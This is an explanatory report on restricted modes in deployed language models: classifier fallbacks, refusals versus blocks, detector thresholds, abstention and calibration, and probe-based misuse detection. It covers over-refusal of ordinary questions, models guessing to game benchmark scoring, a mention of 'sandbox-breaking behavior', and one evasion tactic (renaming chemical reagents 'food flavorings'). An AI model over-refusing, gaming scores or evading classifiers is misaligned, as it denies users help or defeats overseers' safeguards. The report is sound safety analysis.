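# Restricted modes in deployed language models: what triggers them, what a refusal records and how they are tested

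## What restricted modes are and what parts they have

A restricted mode is a state in which a deployed AI system offers less than its normal capability because a signal has triggered a restriction. The system may refuse a request, hand it to a weaker model, withhold a tool or limit an account. Besides the model itself, a language model product includes software that screens the text going in and out, rules for what happens when the screening finds something, logs, and staff who handle complaints. Developers build restricted modes largely from these other parts. The practice spread in 2026, when Anthropic (the company behind Claude) and OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) released models that they judged capable enough in biology or cybersecurity to be dangerous if misused.

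"Protective mode" and "containment mode" have no agreed definitions. Vendors name their own systems, and similar names can refer to quite different mechanisms, so it is more useful to ask what parts a system has.

Suppose a user asks Claude Opus 5.5 a dual-use virology question, one whose answer would help a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme alike. Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes what happens next. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for particular kinds of content, flags the request. The product then reruns it in the same conversation on Opus 5, an older and less capable model. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the answer is labelled with the model that wrote it.

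### From monitored text to review

The sequence begins with the monitored input and output. Anthropic's classifiers check all of the model's input, including stored memory, web search results, files and material from connected services, so a passage in an attached document can cause the switch even if the user typed something innocuous. Classifiers can also check the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at Anthropic that assesses the prompt alone, then assesses the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens (word fragments) as the model produces them. The researchers had found that attackers could instruct a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which makes an answer look harmless without the question.

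Monitoring can also cover the model's own actions. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety work on its Astra model was meant to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own, as well as to stop users from abusing it.

A trigger combines a signal with a rule that sets the consequence. In the virology case, the signal is the classifier's verdict, and the consequence depends on the topic. Requests involving dual-use biology go to Opus 5, and those involving offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits, go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no substitute answer. Anthropic also sets different rules for different models. The same virology question put directly to Opus 5 causes no fallback, because Anthropic considers that model less able to carry out the long research projects that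 could lead to serious risk. Account history can also matter. OpenAI tells users of its API (the interface through which other software calls a model) and of its coding tool Codex that they may see a message about additional safety checks "depending on the request and recent activity" on the account.

The response is what the system does after the trigger fires. Opus 5.5's default response is a fallback, in which a less capable model answers. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to the less capable model. According to Axios, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop tasks, including long-running agent tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity.

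A restricted mode can last beyond the question that triggered it, which is easy to overlook when a user asks only one. After the virology question, the conversation stays on Opus 5 until it ends or the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original question is still in the conversation and the same classifier may flag it again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying.

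The user sees only the notice and the label from this record. Developers who call the model through the API also get fields for the policy category, the model that declined and the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A system can restrict answers without showing any of this. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model more capable than the Opus line of the time, it planned to degrade answers to requests aimed at frontier language model development without telling the user. Researchers objected, and a day after the launch Anthropic promised a visible fallback instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

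Review covers the ways to contest or change a restriction. For a single fallback, the user has a feedback button. Anthropic writes that it uses reports of wrong blocks to narrow its safeguards, which probably helps later users more than the one who complained. Life-science organisations can apply for trusted access, which loosens restrictions after Anthropic has verified the organisation. The process is more formal for restrictions on whole accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* offers an appeal form to banned users and a review request to members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold.

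### Refusals, blocks and restrictions that persist

Either of two mechanisms can leave a user without an answer. In a model refusal, the model itself declines because its developer trained or instructed it to. In a classifier block, a separate detector stops the request or the answer, whatever the model would have written. The two can look alike to the user, but software receives them differently. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier block arrives as a successful response with its stop reason set to "refusal", while a model refusal arrives as ordinary text without that marker. Input that fails a validation check produces an error code instead. A developer who counts only marked responses will therefore miss every model refusal, and one who watches only for errors will miss both kinds.

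Where a restriction sits also determines who can change it and how quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic could not offer both products if the whole restriction were trained into the model, because every customer would then meet the same refusals. A separate classifier also lets the company change what is restricted without retraining the main model.

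Both mechanisms can affect the same request. The fallback model has its own safeguards, so a cybersecurity request that a classifier diverts from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 may be blocked there too. Anyone who wants to know why an answer is missing then has to trace at least two decisions.

Neither mechanism has to affect later requests, so a model can decline one question and answer the next in full. A restriction persists when the system keeps some state for the conversation, as with the virology question, or for the account. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which temporarily make the company's detectors more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies. The company removes them after a period with few or no violations. A user may not notice these filters until a request fails that would have passed before. OpenAI went further with its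 coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *Cyber Safety* describes safeguards that rerouted requests at the account level, and affected developers could regain access to the model by joining a trusted access programme. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme would not suit everyone and said that it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

The move makes sense because a wrong flag on one request means the user loses one answer or gets a somewhat worse one, while a wrong flag on an account also affects answers to requests that no detector would have flagged on their own. But a detector that judges each request in isolation will miss that the same person has been probing it all week, which is presumably why developers still use account signals.

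### Modes that someone chose in advance

In some products, a setting called a "mode" is chosen by the developer rather than switched on by a detector. Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, lets developers choose a mode when they send a request. The two main options in Cohere's *Safety Modes* are "contextual", the default, and "strict", which avoids sensitive topics altogether. Only older models have an "off" option. *Safety Modes* compares a model's responses under the two main settings to a request to explain in gory detail how people died of the plague. In strict mode, the model apologises and declines on the grounds that such details may distress people. In contextual mode, it names the bacterium and describes how fleas carried it and how the victims suffered.

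Cohere implements the setting as a safety instruction in the model's prompt, so a strict refusal is a model refusal, made by following that instruction. The developer knew about the restriction before the first question arrived, and no event in the conversation needs explaining afterwards. A school whose strict mode blocked the plague lesson chose its setting poorly, whereas a biology student flagged by a classifier caused the restriction only by asking a question.

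OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* is also a setting that someone chooses, in this case the user, who turns it on in ChatGPT's security settings and can turn it off for a single chat.

Real products combine user or developer choice with automatic triggers. Cohere's models keep protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, under every setting. Developers can choose a mode, but the API overrides that choice and reverts to contextual mode whenever a request uses tools or supplied documents. Anthropic's switch for automatic fallback lets the user choose beforehand what will happen after a flag, but not whether the flag occurs.

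### Wrong answers and harmful answers

Developers hold answers back for two separate reasons. An answer may be too likely to be wrong, and declining for that reason is called abstaining. Or it may be too likely to help someone do harm, which is the concern behind the virology fallback.

Developers can infer very little about how accurate a model's answers are from how harmful they are, or the reverse. An accurate protocol for making a pathogen more transmissible is dangerous because it is accurate, and a garbled version would be much less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues accounted for this when they hired people to attack a guarded model. They counted an answer as harmful only if it scored at least half as well, on a rubric of required details, as an answer from the same kind of model without safeguards, so an attack that got past the classifier but produced vague or mistaken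 chemistry did not count. A model can also make factual errors, such as inventing a court case or misdating a treaty, on topics that safety classifiers are not meant to cover.

Predicting error and predicting harm therefore require different signals. To predict error, a system needs evidence of how well the model understands the question, such as whether it gives the same answer when asked several times. To predict harm, it needs evidence about the subject of the request and what the answer would let a person do. The model's confidence in an answer doesn't show that the answer is harmless.

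Misuse and model error also call for different responses. Falling back to a weaker model helps prevent misuse because the weaker model knows less. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it sends biology requests to Opus 5 because that model cannot give a malicious user as much help. If the concern were that Fable 5 might get the biology wrong, Opus 5 would usually be a worse choice. A nurse's question about the lethal dose of a medicine can raise both concerns, and a developer who combines them into a single score cannot tell the nurse which one caused the refusal.

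### The four outcomes of a detector

Any detector's decision has four possible outcomes. Flagging a request that the system should restrict is a true positive, and missing one is a false negative. Passing a legitimate request is a true negative, and flagging one is a false positive. Many detectors produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the trigger fires when the score reaches a threshold. The table shows one detector at two thresholds, using invented numbers for 10,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful.

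| Outcome | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives: harmful, restricted | 12 | 18 |
| False negatives: harmful, answered | 8 | 2 |
| False positives: legitimate, restricted | 30 | 250 |
| True negatives: legitimate, answered | 9,950 | 9,730 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches six more harmful requests but restricts 220 more legitimate ones. This trade-off exists because the two groups' scores overlap. If every harmful request scored above every legitimate one, a threshold between them would separate them without error. Such a clean separation is unlikely in biology, where a researcher and an attacker can send nearly the same words. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom.

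Anthropic's enhanced safety filters make detectors more sensitive for repeat violators, accepting more false positives on those accounts in order to catch more harmful content. Improving a detector, by contrast, helps it distinguish harmful from harmless content, so it can reduce false positives without missing more. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content. The retrained classifier may miss some content that the old one caught, but Anthropic gave no figure for this.

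The table also shows that most flags can be mistakes when harmful requests are rare. At the stricter setting of 0.5, 250 of the 268 flagged requests (93%) are legitimate, although the detector restricts only 2.5% of all legitimate requests. An outsider who knew only the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the detector flags (2.68%), could not work out how many flags were mistakes. Published block counts have the same limitation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. The drop benefits users if the eliminated blocks were false positives. Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are equally robust implies that they were, but a count of blocks cannot establish it.

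Some false positives are clear. A writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded. A question about mitochondria triggered a notice that the safeguards "are intentionally broad right now", quoted in NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Harder cases depend on what the classifier is meant to detect. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and dual-use drug design is inside that scope. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* accordingly advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional drug development. If a chemist with a legitimate project gets a fallback, it is a correct detection by Anthropic's definition, but a false positive if the term means a legitimate request that the system restricts.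 Error rates calculated from the same log could therefore differ widely depending on the definition.

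## Triggering on low confidence

A system that withholds unreliable answers needs an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct and a threshold for giving it. The threshold takes only a few lines of algebra to derive, but the estimate is harder to get right. A model with a usable estimate may also answer even when that estimate is below the threshold.

### The abstention rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating this scoring in the instructions of language model tests. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

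p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this number is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the system should answer only when the probability of being right exceeds t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the system should give it. An answer with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points on average, so the system should abstain.

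A developer can also derive the threshold from the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), so a developer who thinks a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good should require 90% confidence. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the idea to Chow (1970).

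The algebra doesn't determine what the penalty should be. Kalai and colleagues concede that an ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. A general chatbot gets both pub quiz questions and questions about drug doses, and no single threshold t suits both.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if answers with higher confidence scores are more likely to be correct.

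In an invented example, a model answers ten questions. Its six right answers have confidence scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.62, and its four wrong answers have scores of 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25.

| Answer only above | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Points at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 0 |
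| 0 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | −6 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows how many extra errors come with answering more questions. Its shape depends on how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the highest-scoring right answer (0.98) and the wrong answer at 0.70 swapped scores, one of the three answers above 0.9 would be wrong. Selective risk at the strictest threshold in the table would rise from 0 to 33%, even though the model's answers would be the same.

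### Where a confidence score comes from

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, distinguishes three grounds for abstaining: the question has no good answer as it stands, the model's confidence in its answer is too low, or answering would conflict with human values. Harm classifiers deal with the third. For the first two, developers can choose among several signals, which differ a good deal in how much computation they need.

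The confidence measure that needs the least extra computation uses probabilities the model already produces. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. Anyone who runs the model can get these numbers, but companies often restrict outside customers' access to them. Because the numbers apply to wording, equivalent answers such as "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability, and each can look doubtful even if the model would almost never name another city. Long answers also score lower than short ones because they contain more tokens.

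A variant called P(True) avoids the problem of wording. The developer shows the model its own answer in a fresh chat, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the option meaning "yes". This requires one extra query per answer. The raw probability can still be very inaccurate. Moon applied a threshold of 0.75 to raw P(True) values from small open models, and the policy scored 0.650, below the 0.75 it would have scored by abstaining every time.

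Developers can also ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage, which works with any model and takes a few tokens. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected such percentages from ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, with an average gap of about 58 points. The gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, since the exam consists of questions that models tend to get wrong.

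Asking the same question several times gives another signal of confidence, but it requires generating several answers instead of one. If the answers differ, the model probably hasn't learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. But a model can also repeat a mistake. When they asked it how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, so at least five of the ten answers gave the same wrong number.

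Agreement between samples is harder to count in free text than in dates or numbers, because two sentences can give the same answer in different words. To calculate semantic entropy, a model first sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, and a higher value means less confidence. Ten samples that all agree give 0, an eight-two split gives 0.50 and a five-five split gives 0.69. Comparing the samples takes computation beyond that needed to generate them. An error repeated across samples still gives low entropy, and a question such as "Name a city in France" gives high entropy because it has many right answers.

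A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and predicts whether the answer will be right. It adds little computing time, but training it requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models reflect whether a problem is solvable, even when the models fail to abstain. A probe can still fail on topics unlike those in its training set.

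### Support from retrieved documents

The remaining signal comes from outside the model. Many products search a collection of documents before answering, and a grounding check measures how well those documents support the answer. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a research prototype for small models that makes two such decisions. Before the model writes, the system decides whether it has found enough evidence to ground a response. After the model writes, a release check uses the same evidence to decide whether to release the answer. When the researchers withheld the evidence from the release check without otherwise changing the check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

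Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a screening layer for language model applications, includes a grounding check that gives each response one score for how well the supplied source supports it and another for how relevant it is to the user's question. The developer sets a threshold for each score, and the guardrail blocks responses that fall below either threshold.

A grounding score measures how well the documents support an answer, so a threshold of 0.75 doesn't mean a 75% chance that the answer is right. An answer that accurately repeats an outdated price list is well supported but wrong. The check can also block a true answer that the documents don't mention. A bank may well want that from its customer service bot, but a student probably wouldn't want it from a tutor. The check also requires a search and a comparison for every answer.

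### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. The abstention rule treats the score as a probability when comparing it with t, so t is the wrong cutoff if the score isn't calibrated.

Later stages of training can worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining (learning from a huge body of text) but lost that calibration after reinforcement learning. In four open model families, Moon found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points between the first fine-tuning stage and the next, which trains on preferences between answers, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling each model's probabilities with one fitted number removed nearly all of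 this increase, so most of the damage is easy to repair.

Developers usually correct miscalibrated scores with labelled data. They measure how often answers with each raw score were right, then replace the raw score with that frequency. In Moon's test on the open model OLMo 3 7B, with t = 0.75, recalibrating P(True) on 100 labelled questions still left the policy scoring lower than abstaining on every question. With 200 labelled questions, the policy scored higher than abstaining, and using all 2,540 improved it only a little more.

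A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6, its calibration is perfect, but the score is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Something similar happened when Moon trained OLMo 3 to state its confidence more accurately. Two of the three trained versions stated 29% for at least 98.9% of their answers. This reduced the average error of the stated confidence, but a threshold of 0.75 made the system abstain on all of these answers.

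### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention picks the threshold from labelled examples and comes with a guarantee that holds even for badly calibrated scores. The developer lets the model answer n questions with known answers and records each score and verdict. For any candidate threshold, let k be the number of those questions that the system would answer wrongly. The developer takes the lowest threshold at which

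(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the error rate that the developer will accept. The extra 1 on top treats the next question as if it were an error. With 999 labelled questions and α = 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers among them. The guarantee is then that the probability of the system answering a new question *and* getting it wrong is at most α.

This guarantee doesn't bound selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions the system answers. A system that answers one question in ten meets a 5% guarantee even if half its answers are wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so the rate can be much higher on medical questions if it is lower elsewhere. A poor confidence score also reduces coverage, because the threshold has to rise until the system gives few enough wrong answers.

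The assumption is exchangeability, which means that the labelled questions and the new one must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this assumption, but live traffic often doesn't because users bring new topics and a product launch or news event changes what they ask.

Moon's results show what can happen when new questions differ from the ones used for calibration. He tested ordinary recalibrated thresholds, not conformal abstention, but both methods depend on the old and new questions being similar. With t = 0.75, he calibrated a threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of short factual questions. The models answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than if they had abstained on all of them. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the models too cautious, which did less damage. If developers can't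 calibrate on questions like those users will ask, they should probably use harder ones.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of training. Some facts in the pretraining text, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. The researchers prove that after pretraining alone, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know" instead.

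Kalai and colleagues argue that the later stages don't do this well because of the tests that developers compete on. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, which is the abstention rule with a penalty of 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the birthday example again: a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for an answer that contains an invented fact.

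OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but its selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, was about 76%, compared with 54% for the newer model. If a right answer gained one point, a wrong answer lost one and an abstention scored zero, even the newer model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

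If incentives cause the guessing, penalising errors in training should reduce it. A common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this sets a fixed threshold, because answering scores better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above 0.5, however hard the questions are. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) varied the penalty while training a small open model on grade-school maths. Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so answering and abstaining would break even at a penalty of 2.34. The models from two training runs at a quarter of that penalty abstained on 1% and 3% of new problems. In both runs at four times the break-even penalty, the models abstained on 99% or more, including every problem that the original model had solved eight times out of eight.

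So the penalty switched the whole model between answering and giving up, regardless of a question's difficulty. In a run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of problems, because training raised its accuracy past the 75% that made answering worthwhile before it had learned to give up. Larger models may learn finer distinctions, but this evidence suggests that a developer who raises the penalty could end up with a model that refuses easy questions as readily as hard ones.

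Fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" also has problems. Wen and colleagues cite one study in which the skill seemed to carry over between tasks, another in which it carried over poorly, and two in which the models started declining questions they could have answered.

### Whether models recognise unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions have no good direct answer because the answer is unknown, the premise is false, or a necessary detail is missing. One example gives a dog's prednisone dose as 5 mg per kg and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. For the maths and science sets, the researchers deleted necessary context from problems in existing tests. They measured how often a model abstained when it should have, using a judge model to identify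 abstentions. The judge was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked, so small differences between models mean little.

The results ran from near-perfect abstention on a set of famous unanswered questions to almost none on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made little difference; Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did worse. The researchers compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on some datasets. Its working often contained doubts that were missing from its final answer. The researchers suspect that training on problems with checkable answers rewards definite answers too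 strongly. One open model's abstention dropped after exactly that stage of training, which supports this explanation.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones show similar problems. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six vision-language models on 6,069 robot instructions, each paired with a picture. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was not in the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. In the second case, asking the user would have resolved the ambiguity. Within the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort again meant less abstention, and model size made little difference.

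*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers to some questions and counted how often models answered those questions anyway instead of declining. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered the fewest on every benchmark, but it still answered 17% on a reading test, 38% on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 54% on a medical test with images. The Qwen models answered between 90% and 100% on every benchmark.

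### Whether models respond to the stakes

Wang and colleagues tested the simplest way to set t, which is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. They used penalties from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The ten models still answered almost everything, and adding an instruction to use their own confidence in deciding made no real difference.

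Moon found that the wording of the instruction strongly affects how often small open models abstain, while the number in it, t, has almost no effect. He tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. With t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the first result would think the models were following the rule. Frontier models may do somewhat better. Moon cites a case study in which four of them abstained more as t rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

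Moon trained OLMo 3 on the rule at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, but the model still didn't follow it reliably at other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where the lower threshold should have led it to answer more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at t = 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. The rule is a poor safeguard in this model if a harmless instruction about length can switch it off. The same training worked better on a Qwen model.

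Alternatively, software outside the model can make the decision, withholding the answer if a score is below t. Moon did this with recalibrated P(True) on the same 500 questions.

| t | "I abstain" line: answered | Right when answered | Outside threshold: answered | Right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

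As t rises, the outside threshold traces a risk-coverage curve, with fewer answers and fewer errors, while the prompt gives about the same coverage and risk at every t. The outside threshold's advantage in points was clear at 0.5, uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. It also had help that a deployed system wouldn't get, because Moon recalibrated the scores with labels from the same set of questions.

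Wang and colleagues applied an external threshold to stated confidence, which improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam when wrong answers carried high penalties. They take this as evidence that the confidence statements are useful. But all ten models still scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. Even if software enforces the threshold exactly, a model can lose points when its stated confidence is too high.

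Published error rates can mislead a developer who is choosing a model for this purpose. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 hard factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. Wrong answers lost as many points as right answers gained, and only three models scored above 0. The paper's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which includes abstentions and partly correct answers. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of all questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a rate of 26%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, these figures imply a selective risk (the share of given answers that are wrong) of about 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it abstained much more often,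 but the answers it gave were no more reliable.

### What a system does with a low score

When its confidence score is low, a system can do more than decline to answer. If the question lacks a detail, the system can ask for it, as a vet would ask for a dog's weight. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, asking for clarification is better than giving a confident answer that may be wrong. If the model lacks a fact, the system can search for it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and low hallucination rates are well suited to this, because their abstentions can serve as the signal to call a search tool. The system can also pass the question to a person or, like Amazon's guardrail, block the answer.

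The threshold depends on what the model does instead of answering. The rule p > t assumes that not answering is worth 0. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and consulting a human expert, who is always right, deducts 0.4. Handing the question over is then worth 0.6, so the model should answer only if p − 3(1 − p) > 0.6, which means p > 0.9. The option of consulting the expert raises the threshold from 75% to 90%, so the threshold should drop back to 75% when the expert is unavailable.

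A system cannot choose among these responses from a single confidence score, because any of these reasons can make the score low. For example, a system may correctly measure its uncertainty about the weight of the user's dog, but searching the web won't find the answer. To choose well, it also needs a separate judgement of whether the question is answerable at all, like the one in Wen and colleagues' framework.

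A low confidence score concerns one answer, so it gives little reason for a restriction that outlasts that answer. A low score on a question about medieval tax law is almost no evidence that the model will get the same user's next question, about fractions, wrong. Zhou and colleagues' prototype therefore handles each request independently. A lasting restriction could make sense if the cause lasts, for example if the document search is down for an hour and no answer can be grounded. The persistent restrictions at Anthropic and OpenAI, such as the enhanced safety filters and account-level rerouting, respond instead to suspected misuse, where one request can be evidence about the next.

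## Triggering on a suspected policy violation

A system detects misuse by estimating whether an exchange breaks a rule, such as a ban on help with chemical weapons. The developer sets a threshold on that estimate, as with a confidence score. But some users try to fool the detector, and the check has to run while the answer is still appearing on screen.

Cunningham and colleagues describe such a system in unusual detail. In December 2025, they ran it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic now lists six newer models with safety classifiers, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1, and those classifiers may work differently.

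### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a student asks Sonnet 4.5 how vaccine makers grow a weakened virus. A linear probe turns the model's activations at each token into a score, and the system smooths the scores over recent tokens. If the smoothed score stays below a first threshold, the system sends the answer without further checks. About 94.5% of traffic stayed below this threshold.

The system sends the other 5.5% to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for this job. Crossing the first threshold doesn't stop the answer. The system combines both scores first:

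z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a logit, a score that can be any real number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a number between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05. If the student's exchange gets 2 from the probe and −3 from the second classifier, the final logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which converts to 0.44, compared with 0.88 from the probe alone. If 0.44 is below the final threshold, the student sees nothing unusual. Otherwise, the system stops the answer.

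The near-equal weights make sense because the two detectors are about equally good and tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe almost matched the Haiku classifier. Pairing the Haiku classifier with the probe worked better than pairing it with another text classifier, even though the probe takes far less compute to run. The probe's scores also agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the other text classifier's did, probably because the probe uses the main model's internal state while the classifiers process only the text. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure performance, so the measured gain may be slightly too large.

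### The probe and its smoothing

The probe's estimate at token t is

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at that token from all the model's layers. W holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b to get the logit zₜ. Training finds values of W and b that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

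The probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations it uses. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer needs a new one for each new model. Their probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, which is a good reason not to refuse requests based on the probe alone.

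A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

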